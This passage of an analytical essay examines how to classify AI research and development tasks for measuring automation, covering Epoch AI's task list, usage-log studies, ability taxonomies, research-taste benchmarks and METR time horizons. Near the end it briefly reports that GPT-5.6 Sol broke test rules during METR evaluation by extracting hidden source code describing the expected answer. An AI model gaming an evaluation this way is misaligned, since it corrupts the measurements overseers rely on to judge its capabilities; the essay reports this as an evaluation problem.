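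### One branch in detail: monitoring a run

Epoch AI divides the fourth category, Run, into three subcategories. Subcategory 4.1 is monitoring runs. Subcategory 4.2 is hardware infrastructure operations, which means keeping large clusters healthy, well used and quick to recover from faults. This work had no natural place in a stage-based scheme. Subcategory 4.3 is inference reliability engineering, which means keeping the released product stable and fast.

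Epoch AI defines 4.1 as monitoring training, reinforcement learning and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge, and getting the runs working properly again.

Watching is the most routine of these. Owen's participants described checking logs to follow a run's progress, and one gave "babysitting training runs" as an example of very labour-intensive work. Catching a problem requires an engineer to distinguish a real fault from normal fluctuations in the loss curve, since a false alarm can needlessly stop an expensive run and a missed fault can waste days of computing. Restoring the run may require restarting it from a saved copy, skipping some of the data or changing a setting, and each choice can affect the final model.

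An AI system could therefore be excellent at the first activity and unsafe to trust with the third. Software that reads every log and alerts an engineer at night saves a lot of labour, but the engineer still has to get up and repair the run. If a rater gave all of 4.1 one score, readers would not know whether AI had taken over the repairs or only the monitoring.

Subcategory 4.1 also combines runs of very different sizes, from an evaluation that takes an hour to a pre-training run that takes months. A mistake in the pre-training run costs far more. Stage tags would let an evaluator distinguish the two.

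### Where to file a failed training run

Suppose a pre-training run has gone well for three weeks when the loss jumps and stays high. The engineer on duty sees the jump in the logs and pauses the job. She looks for a faulty chip and finds none. She repeats the relevant steps on a single machine, where the loss jumps again, and traces the problem to a damaged batch of text that the data-loading code should have rejected. She corrects the code and restarts the run from a copy saved before the jump.

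Parts of the episode fit four tasks with different ratings in Owen's scheme, though most engineers would call the whole episode debugging. The last column gives the most likely place for each part in the 2026 list.

| Part of the episode | Owen's task | Opinion in 2024 | Likely place in the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the jump and restoring the run | Monitoring training runs | Easier | 4.1 Monitoring runs |
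| Looking for a faulty chip | Organising distributed training | Unclear | 4.2 Hardware infrastructure operations |
| Reproducing the error and correcting the code | Debugging | Easier | Build |
| Working out why the loss jumped | Analysing results | Harder | Analyze |

The boundary between the last two rows is particularly unclear. Owen lists "finding causes for errors" under debugging and "deducing causes for system behaviors" under analysing results. A jump in the loss is both an error and a behaviour of the system, so a rater could file the search for its cause under either task. The choice matters because participants thought debugging would be easier to automate than analysing results.

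Raters can also disagree about whether to classify the work by the symptom, which appeared in a run (Run), or by the cause, which was in the code (Build). The engineer doesn't know the cause when she starts work, so the same hours could be in different categories in a time sheet filled in that morning and a report written a week later. One of Owen's participants estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, but only if everything after the code first fails to work counts as debugging.

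The kind of fault also matters. Three participants thought that explicit errors might be easier for AI to debug than unwanted behaviour without an error message. One described the difficult case as code that runs normally but gives mathematically wrong results. The damaged batch of text is a fault of this type, but Owen's summary gives "debugging" a single rating.

The way a rater files the episode changes the reported figures. Suppose it took ten hours. An AI system did the three hours of monitoring and hardware checks and the one hour of code correction, and the engineer spent six hours finding the cause. One rater files everything under Run and reports that Run was 40% automated. Another splits the episode and reports that Run and Build were 100% automated and Analyze 0%. Both would report the same total, 40%, but a reader can tell only from the second rater's figures that the engineer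 did all of the analysis.

Classifying work by its output would settle most of these cases. Work that produces a healthy run goes under Run, work that produces changed code under Build, and work that produces an explanation under Analyze. The six hours then belong in Analyze, whatever the engineer calls them. But applying the rule requires records that separate the steps, and a usage log may show the whole episode as one long session with an AI agent.

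### How AI companies sort research sessions

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (Hermle, Jones, Althoff et al., 2026) is the closest large example of the log-sorting that Epoch AI proposed, though it covers the work of scientists outside the AI companies. It examines about 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026. About 129,000 are ordinary conversations or Cowork sessions, and 78,000 are Claude Code sessions. Anthropic sorted them using a classification called SciNet. It contains 7,262 tasks in 34 fields and 318 subfields, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026).

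For each kind of work, Anthropic compared the share of sessions with the estimated share of researchers' time. The figures below cover sessions outside Claude Code and come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Kind of work | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 1.2 |
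| Data collection | 28.6% | 11.5% | 0.4 |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% | 2.0 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 0.6 |

In Claude Code, data analysis rises to 48.1% of sessions, and work on ideas and hypotheses falls to 2.1%. The figure for data collection is low because much of science involves physical work. Anthropic also had a language model rate how capable AI is at each task. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that the fifth of tasks rated highest received two to four times as much use as their share of research time would predict. Researchers barely used Claude for the bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks.

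Physical work can't explain the low figure for ideas. Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that they ranked ideation and data gathering higher among the activities important to research results. Owen's participants likewise described planning as vital but quick. Scientists may prefer to come up with ideas themselves, or they may find AI's suggestions weak. Session counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and they weight a two-minute question the same as an afternoon's work.

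The study is more useful for classifying AI R&D tasks than for estimating how much of that work AI does. AI and machine-learning researchers, who make up 1.2% of the world's researchers, account for 5% of the Claude sessions and 15.2% of the Claude Code sessions, so the figures mostly describe other sciences. The sessions also come from consumer accounts, so they probably exclude most work inside frontier AI companies.

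The categories also don't transfer neatly to AI research. For a biologist, data collection means making measurements. For an AI researcher, it could mean gathering text to train a model, which resembles Build, or recording the results of an experiment, which resembles Run. Data analysis is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic put almost half of the research sessions in a coding tool under data analysis, which suggests that it sorted code by its purpose. A rater using a list with a separate Build category could put the same sessions there. An evaluator has to say whether "function" means what a person is doing or why.

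Anthropic then modeled how AI could affect scientific output. In its scenarios, current capabilities would roughly double output in statistics and computer science, and fully automating every non-physical step would raise it by up to 15 or 16 times. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic's researchers emphasize that these are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts.

Two other companies sorted scientists' use of AI in the same autumn, with different classes. Liao and colleagues counted over half a million individual messages to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing together make up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. In Anthropic's sessions, data analysis is the most common use. This difference could come from how use was counted rather than from how the two groups of scientists work. A long analysis and a quick question about a paper might each count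 as one session but contain very different numbers of messages, and averaging over scientists gives light users as much weight as heavy ones.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) applied a new taxonomy of scientific tasks to 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and found that scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. Because the three companies use different sets of classes, readers can't tell from the published shares whether Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini serve different parts of research. Epoch AI hoped to provide, among other things, a common list of classes for AI R&D.

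### Research loops back on itself

Researchers do not always decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate in that order. Owen's participants moved back and forth between these six categories of work. Repetition alone is not a problem for the classification, because a researcher who returns to coding five times is still doing Build work.

Work nested inside a larger task is a more serious difficulty. Owen describes how a researcher who hits a bug while implementing an idea forms a hypothesis about its cause, then designs, runs and interprets a small experiment. This small cycle contains the same functions as the large one, so a rater could file all of it under Build, because it helps build the larger experiment, or split it across several categories. Denain, Kwon and Ho concede that AI R&D is messy and that their classes should become more exclusive and exhaustive. The output rule helps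 here too, provided the evaluator also sets a minimum size for a separate task.

The functions also depend on one another, and rating each one separately hides this. One of Owen's participants imagined asking an agent to test a method from a paper and getting back code that doesn't compile, along with a report that the method failed. The researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake, so unreliable work in Build makes the results hard to analyze. Another participant argued that researchers come to understand an experiment partly by writing its novel code themselves and noticing every decision they make. If he is right, fully automating Build could make a company's researchers worse at Analyze.

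### A list made by reading and brainstorming

Nobody has shown that the sixty-odd tasks cover the work at a frontier company. Denain, Kwon and Ho call the list a first attempt and ask AI researchers to report missing tasks and inaccurate descriptions. That is reasonable for a first version, but volunteers are more likely to correct an entry they recognise than to notice work that nobody has written down. One of Owen's participants said that much of his work was dealing with problems in large clusters, which a typical research paper would not mention, so a literature review would tend to miss it.

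Owen acknowledged similar limits in his interviews, where participants could only estimate how they spent their time, and suggested measuring it through screen recordings. An easier check would be for a company to sort a sample of sessions from its internal usage logs with the list. Sessions that didn't fit any category would point to missing tasks. But logs only record work in which somebody used AI, so the company would need screen recordings or diaries to find missing tasks in other work.

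### AI may not work as people do

Epoch AI's list describes how people do AI R&D today, and AI systems may do it differently. Denain, Kwon and Ho, who wrote the list, raise this objection and give the mild example of the summary memo, which AI systems may never need to write. More seriously, future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. In that case, Denain, Kwon and Ho write, a list based on human workflows "would completely miss the action" and would at least need revision.

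If AI agents don't need memos, that affects the memo-writing task more than the Communicate category. AI systems that work together still have to pass on their findings, so the category would remain even if its tasks changed. People also need something to read while they supervise the research, so a company that stopped producing memos because its agents didn't need them would make those agents harder to oversee.

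Some research already seems to follow a different pattern. The agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment did thousands of training runs, which no human team would do. When runs cost so little, choosing the next experiment carefully matters less because an agent can try more of them. An evaluator whose task list gave equal attention to choosing experiments and running them would misjudge where the progress came from. The same approach would be far too expensive for full-size models, so choosing carefully still matters there.

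The physicist Matthew Schwartz describes another departure from the human pattern in a guest post for Anthropic, which NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* summarises. At first he used Claude much like a graduate student and had to pull it back from dead ends. He then began looking for "Claude-shaped" problems, which suit the model's broad knowledge and its coding and mathematical abilities, and he reports 36 manuscripts across 18 fields in three months. A list of his former tasks would not have shown this change, because he chose different problems instead of automating his old work step by step.

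Schwartz's account also supports keeping the broad functions, because deciding and analysing were still necessary and people still did much of both. Many of the results were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, and experts had to steer the work. An ecologist told him that one finding would probably meet with indifference, then helped him turn it into a better model. Claude also declared success too early and could not reliably judge what was interesting.

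AI can also add tasks to the list. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output. Liao and colleagues found that scientists follow up on AI's output after about a third of requests, for example to have it checked or revised. Researchers checked one another's work before AI, but verifying a machine's output many times a day was not a distinct part of the job. If the list has no entry for this task, an evaluator who counts the hours AI saves will miss the time people spend checking its output.

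## Classifying tasks by the skill they demand

A skill-based scheme would group working out why the loss jumped with choosing which idea to test next, because both call for research judgement even though they are different functions. Psychologists developed this way of classifying human work. Edwin Fleishman and Marilyn Quaintance call it the ability-requirements approach in *Taxonomies of Human Performance* (1984). It grew out of a project that the American Institutes for Research began in 1967 for the US Defense Department's research agency.

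### How psychologists infer an ability

*Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance* (Theologus, Romashko and Fleishman, 1970), an early report from the project, explains the reasoning. Researchers give the same people many tasks. If those who do well on tasks A, B and C tend to do badly on D, E and F, then A, B and C probably share some process that the others lack. The researchers postulate an ability to explain the pattern, then vary the tasks to find out where that ability stops applying. They use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying factors behind the correlations between scores. A task's loading on a factor shows how closely performance on the task follows that factor.

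The resulting abilities often differ from the everyday ones. "Strength" is at least three abilities, because people who are good at one kind of strength task are not reliably good at the others. Spatial visualisation, by contrast, is a single ability that contributes to aerial navigation, blueprint reading and dentistry. Theologus and colleagues thought "problem-solving" was too broad a class to predict performance and "rotates control knob" too narrow. By that standard, "coding" and "research taste" seem too broad.

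Raters then give each task a profile of abilities instead of putting it in a single class. They first decide whether the task needs a given ability at all. If it does, they rate on a seven-point scale the lowest amount with which a person could still do the task without error. Applied to AI R&D, with invented ratings, the result might look like this:

| Task | Coding | Diagnosis | Research taste |
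|---|---|---|---|
| Write a script that loads training data | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Find out why the loss jumped | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Choose next month's experiments | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Theologus and Fleishman (1971), in a later report of the same series, tested whether such ratings predict performance. Nine university students rated 38 tasks, most of them tests of hand and arm movement, for which an earlier study had scores from 400 people. For 27 of the tasks, the researchers could express the average score as units completed per second. A formula combining the ratings on three abilities predicted that speed with a correlation of 0.64, which accounts for about 41% of the variation. The researchers had not yet tried the formula on new tasks.

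The students' most common mistake was to see abilities that a task didn't need. They ranked two posture tests joint second of the 38 tasks for control precision, while the performance data put them 23rd and about 28th. Agreement between raters was practically zero on three of the eight scales that the researchers examined closely. Someone who decides from a description that an AI R&D task "needs taste" could easily make the same mistake, and there are no scores from 400 researchers to check that judgment against.

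### Engineering, coding and research taste

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the building of a frontier model into engineering and research, much like the split between research engineers and research scientists. These categories are closer to functions than to skills. Anthropic's more important division, between carrying out well-specified work and choosing goals, applies to both. Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it is still far behind them at choosing goals in either category. Anthropic illustrates this with the engineering tasks its employees receive as they gain experience, which require increasing judgement. A beginner repairs a broken export button, a more experienced engineer investigates why the network slows down under load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next.

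Forecasters usually separate coding from research taste. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model by the group behind AI 2027, the first major milestone is an AI system that fully automates coding. Coding labour *L* and computing power *C*, each adjusted for diminishing returns, determine how many experiments a company can get through:

*X* = (α*C*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

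Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ is about −0.155. Because ρ is negative, the term for labour shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and *X* approaches α^(1/ρ) × *C*. Even with unlimited coding labour, the number of experiments can't exceed this limit. Taste instead changes how much a company learns from each experiment. In the model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so the latter would learn roughly as much from 100 experiments as the median researcher would from 370.

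METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts when AI R&D will be automated without treating research taste and software engineering as separate skills. The paper acknowledges that its model therefore cannot forecast how fast AI improves afterwards, when superhuman taste might matter a great deal.

Classifying tasks by skill could let evaluators run fewer tests. Suppose three skills accounted for performance on all of the sixty-odd tasks in Epoch AI's list. Raters would need to give each task a skill profile only once, and evaluators could then test each new model on three skills instead of sixty tasks. They could also predict the model's performance on tasks that have no benchmark, such as organising training across many machines.

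The prediction depends on how skills combine. Theologus and Fleishman's formula is a weighted sum, so strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. But their scale rates the minimum amount of each ability that a task requires, which implies that a system succeeds only if it meets every minimum. Under the minimum rule, a model with levels of 7 in coding, 6 in diagnosis and 3 in taste can do the first two tasks in the table but not the third. Under a weighted sum, its strength in coding might make it look capable of choosing next month's experiments.

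### Tests of research judgement

Few benchmarks test research judgement, because the right answer is hard to determine. *AAAR-1.0* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by dividing research into short tasks with a clear input and output. In one task, a model reads part of a paper and judges whether an equation is correct. The dataset has 1,049 real equations, each with three false versions that GPT-4 wrote and human experts checked. The score, F1, combines the share of accepted equations that are correct with the share of correct equations that the model accepts. Accepting every equation scores 40%, and the best models of the time scored about 46%.

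Another task is closer to research taste: the model reads a paper up to the first experiment and proposes the experiments that should follow. Ten experienced researchers had listed the key experiments in 100 papers, with the reason for each. The models' proposals were more varied than the human ones, but many were trivial, impractical or irrelevant. Lou and colleagues also had models look for weaknesses in 993 conference submissions, and the models tended to produce criticisms vague enough to fit almost any paper. All these scores are for models that are now at least two years old. The experiment task also has a lasting drawback, because its reference answers include only the experiments in the original paper, so a good experiment that isn't among them gets no credit.

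*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* introduces TastyBench, which uses citations as the standard for judging research taste. The post distinguishes strategic taste, choosing a goal, from tactical taste, choosing how to reach it. The benchmark uses 38 papers, selected from 200 early-2024 papers on reinforcement learning for language models because they proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. The papers are ranked by citation velocity, the slope of a line fitted to each paper's citations over its first 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, without results. The model under test then compares the ideas two at a time, and its choices produce a second ranking. The taste score is the correlation between the two rankings.

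Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 when it could read the full introduction and methods sections, which often discuss the results. The builders took that figure as a rough lower bound for superhuman taste. They concluded that the models fell short of superhuman taste, but did not conclude that the models were worse than people, partly because the builders consider citation velocity a flawed measure.

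Using citations to measure research taste has flaws. A paper can gather citations because a famous laboratory wrote it or because its code is convenient. The sample is a bigger problem. Much of a researcher's taste lies in turning down ideas that would have failed, but every paper in the sample had at least 20 citations, so it probably includes few failed ideas.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, uses expert opinions instead of citations. Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their scores in pairs and Baig and colleagues dropped every judgement made without strong confidence.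 The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart. The experts' estimated accuracy on these 92 pairs is 77%.

The best model, Fable 5, scored 60%. The standard error for guessing on 92 pairs is about five points, so this score is only just distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish the other 18 models from guessing. The experts' initial 53% may matter more for a taxonomy. If experienced researchers disagree that much about which project is better, "research taste" could refer to several different preferences. The filtering removes most of the disagreement, but it also removes the close decisions, for which a laboratory would most want good judgement.

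### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested judgement on a smaller scale, using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these sessions, the researcher took a detour. Anthropic gave several Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the rest of the session, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

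Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the person had chosen badly, and warns that this makes the comparison between people and models unfair. A model with mediocre judgement could win many of these comparisons by proposing something ordinary. The improvement over time is better evidence, since every model was tested on the same moments. If the two results were independent, the 13-point rise would be about twice its standard error. Repeating the comparison with human judges would still be useful, in case a Claude judge favours steps that another Claude would take.

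The test also covers only part of research taste. Finding out why a run crashes overlaps with debugging and requires tactical choices about a problem someone has already chosen. A model could improve steadily at this and still be unable to tell a good research proposal from a poor one, which is roughly what the two Anthropic tests' results would suggest.

### Good engineering and rejected papers

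Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgement and engineering together in what they call shadow evaluations. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review what the agent produces. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

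The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One studied the personas that language models adopt. The other, TabPFN, studied how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 of model use, and computing power that the original authors thought sufficient.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics, a bug in the harness, a longer deadline and a request for clearer prose. Nine of the 11 project collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the papers were clear rejections. Reviewers gave the personas paper 2 and the TabPFN paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

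The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, and both reviewers found them similar to their own early ideas. The agents made their mistakes later. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them within 14 hours, based on small experiments. It spent the remaining time, about 110 hours, arguing that no such detector could work. AI reviewers that the agents could consult raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

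Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, Codex, and saw similar failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, but the scores are low enough that a somewhat more lenient reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too. Some of the core team are also publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. The team published the reviews, and the logs that did not concern the still-private paper, so that others could check their interpretation.

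The results favour the minimum rule over the weighted sum, because excellent engineering did not make up for poor judgement. They also suggest that judgement involves several skills. The agents proposed sensible ideas and AI reviewers found the faults in the work, but the agents did not work out which faults were fatal or change course. It is also unclear how skilled the reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive.

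### From a score to a skill

Nobody can observe judgement directly. The logs show that an agent dropped a hypothesis after a small experiment, but a person has to infer why. The collaborators on the shadow evaluations read the same logs and disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged poorly or had fixed on an early belief. Each diagnosis would put the failure in a different skill class, which would change the benchmark to watch.

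Real tasks are harder to classify this way because they mix skills. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran experiments that were too small, which looks like poor judgement about evidence. But it had spent most of its $3,000 budget testing hypotheses before it began to scale one up, and it used the whole budget in just over two days. Some of the apparent bad research judgement was therefore bad budgeting, which an evaluator who rated only the finished paper would miss.

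Scores can also have causes unrelated to the skill. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' earlier preferences, some scored higher, but their written justifications often relied on shortcuts such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Low scores may not reflect a lack of skill either. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. A company may also weaken a model on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues left out Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI R&D.

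Sometimes a property of the task explains the result better than any skill does. *When AI builds itself* describes another experiment, in which Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, and they designed every experiment themselves. But the problem came with a numerical score that people had defined in advance, so an agent could see at once whether an idea had worked. The result doesn't show that AI is now good at designing experiments in general, because the agents in the shadow evaluations designed theirs badly. The supervision agents' result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

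The human analogy is the weakest part of the scheme. Fleishman's abilities come from correlations among people, whose abilities develop together through similar schooling and careers. A person who can run hundreds of experiments on rented chips and write up the results has usually also learned when to abandon an idea, but Opus 4.8 evidently had not. Kirgis and colleagues point out that models do extremely well on difficult software benchmarks but have not mastered trick questions that depend on noticing a false premise. A good coding score may therefore be almost no evidence of a model's judgement, even if it is some evidence of a human applicant's.

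### Evidence that a skill class is real

Evaluators could repeat Fleishman's procedure with AI models in place of people. If research taste is one skill, models that do well on one test of it should do well on the others. The existing tests differ in both the choice a model has to make and the standard used to judge it, so agreement between their results would be evidence that research taste is one skill.

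| Test | What the model chooses | What decides the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues, experiment task | Experiments for a paper | The experiments in the paper |
| TastyBench | The better of two ideas | Growth in citations |
| Baig and colleagues | The better of two proposals | Safety researchers' preferences |
| Anthropic, next-step test | What to do next in a session | A Claude that knows the ending |

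Scores that rise together are not enough, however, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Evaluators have to remove this general improvement first. Let *r*₁₂ be the correlation between two taste tests across a set of models, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the correlation of each test with a coding score. The correlation that remains after allowing for coding is

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*r*₂) / √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

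Suppose the two taste tests correlate at 0.7. If each also correlates at 0.8 with coding, the correlation between them falls to 0.17 after controlling for coding, which means they mostly measure general ability. If each correlates at only 0.4 with coding, the correlation between them is still 0.64 after the same adjustment, and the tests probably share something beyond general ability.

The present data are too poor for this calculation. Almost every model scores near chance on the safety proposals, so the differences between models are largely noise. Anthropic's published next-step results cover nine models, all versions of Claude. Tests that spread models' scores more widely would help, as would results for more models from different companies.

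A stricter check is to predict how models will score on new tasks. An evaluator would give each task a skill profile, fit the formula on some of the tasks, and publish forecasts for tasks that no model has yet tried. If the forecasts don't beat a simple guess from each model's average score, the skill classes add nothing. Training could also provide evidence about which skills are distinct. If practice at judging proposals also made a model better at abandoning a failing project, the two would look like one skill. Otherwise, they should have separate classes.

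Until somebody has done this, skill labels are more useful as notes on individual tasks than as the classes of a taxonomy. An evaluator can record that a task seems to need research taste and report how models did on it, without rating any model's taste.

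## How finely to divide tasks, and which properties to record

Evaluators who sort tasks by stage, function or skill must still decide how large each task should be. "Pre-train a model" could be one entry on a list or several hundred. How finely the list divides the work (its granularity) affects what a rating can show.

In its task list, Epoch AI split a task into several entries if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also divided work more finely where the work requires taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, because people seem to disagree about such tasks. With finer entries, people who disagree about whether AI has "taste" can at least identify which decisions they disagree about.

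### Splitting an ablation study

In an ablation study, researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. Suppose a team has made five changes to its training method, the new model is better, and the team wants to know which changes matter. The team chooses which changes to remove and what size of model to test them on. It then writes code that switches off one change without disturbing the others, launches the runs, and watches them. Finally, it interprets the results, for example by deciding whether a small drop in the score is a real effect or luck.

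Listing "run an ablation study" as a single task would hide partial automation, because the task's rating might barely change even if AI went from writing a fifth of the code to writing all of it.

Epoch AI's rule clearly separates coding from choosing and interpreting, because AI has been much better at code than at research judgement. It also separates launching runs from monitoring them, even though the same engineer often does both. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), agents completed 79% of the monitoring jobs that researchers gave them but only 35% of the launches. The study therefore needs five entries: choosing, coding, launching, monitoring and interpreting.

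Averages over a whole class hide similar differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives OpenAI's success rates as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The rate was 25% for writing inference code, which a function-based scheme would also count as building.

### What very small tasks leave out

A researcher who does the whole study carries knowledge from one part to the next. For example, when she interprets the results, she remembers that one run crashed and restarted with a different setting. An AI system that receives each part ready-made doesn't have to carry knowledge between them, so it can rate highly on all five parts even if the whole study still needs a person. Errors also accumulate, even when the parts are easy to join. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each part, and the chances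 are independent, it completes all five only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, which gives evaluators a reason to stop splitting. By this definition, a thousand one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Several hours of debugging a complex system are a single task, because each fix reveals new problems, and understanding them requires knowing what has already failed.

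The two rules conflict over the ablation study. Its parts will probably become automatable at different times, which favours splitting it, but they also depend on shared knowledge, which favours keeping it whole. An evaluator can rate the five parts separately and also test the complete study.

*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that a component such as retrieval or summarisation is too small to support a claim about work, and that an occupation is too large. Its unit is the "work activity", and it derives 18 of these from O*NET, including design, troubleshooting and analysis. These are far too coarse for AI R&D, where an ablation study alone could involve all three. For tasks that mix activities, though, the paper usefully recommends that a benchmark's builders say which activities the scored result required and which were only part of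 the setting. For instance, an agent that receives a list of ablations to run can get full marks without choosing any of them.

Small tasks also go out of date sooner, because they tend to describe a method. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers with their experiments. According to OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI links the decline to coding agents, which colleagues say are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. An entry such as "take a failing experiment to the infrastructure team" would now be nearly useless, whereas "get a failing experiment working" would still describe real work. Evaluators can make a fine-grained list last longer by wording its entries as results.

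### The forecast inside the splitting rule

Epoch AI's rule requires people to guess how AI will progress before they have measured anything. Someone who expects AI to master coding years before judgement would split the ablation study, while someone who expects one system to learn everything the study requires at about the same time would leave it whole. They would write different task lists even after watching the same researchers. If they used those lists to forecast automation, each forecast would partly repeat the assumption behind its list.

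The guess also affects the share of tasks counted as automated. Suppose AI can write the ablation code, launch the runs and watch them, but can't choose the ablations or interpret the results. It can do three of the five tasks, or 60%. If an evaluator who wants more detail about taste then divides choosing and interpreting into three decisions each, AI can do three of nine tasks, or 33%, although its abilities haven't changed. Epoch AI divided taste more finely, which lowers the share in this way.

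Splits based on evidence are safer than splits based on forecasts. OpenAI's success rates justify separating launches from monitoring, whatever one expects over the next five years. But such evidence is available only after AI has begun to do the work. Until then, evaluators can record the date and reason for each split and keep the undivided entry, so that others can merge the parts if the forecast proves wrong.

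### Length in human time

Some properties affect how hard a task is for AI under any scheme, and evaluators have measured length most thoroughly. For most of its test tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

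*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

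How long a task takes people is far from a complete measure of its difficulty. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If length determined difficulty, it would succeed about half the time on nearly all of them.

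METR has also had trouble measuring the longest horizons. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this set of tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

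Longer tasks are expensive to time. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. Cheating also makes results uncertain. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model broke the rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

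METR updated its measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 16-hour warning applied to the older set of tasks.

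Anyone who records how long a task takes should also record for whom. METR's testers know nothing about a project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. A researcher who wrote the project's code last month might finish the same task much sooner.

### Well-specified and open-ended tasks

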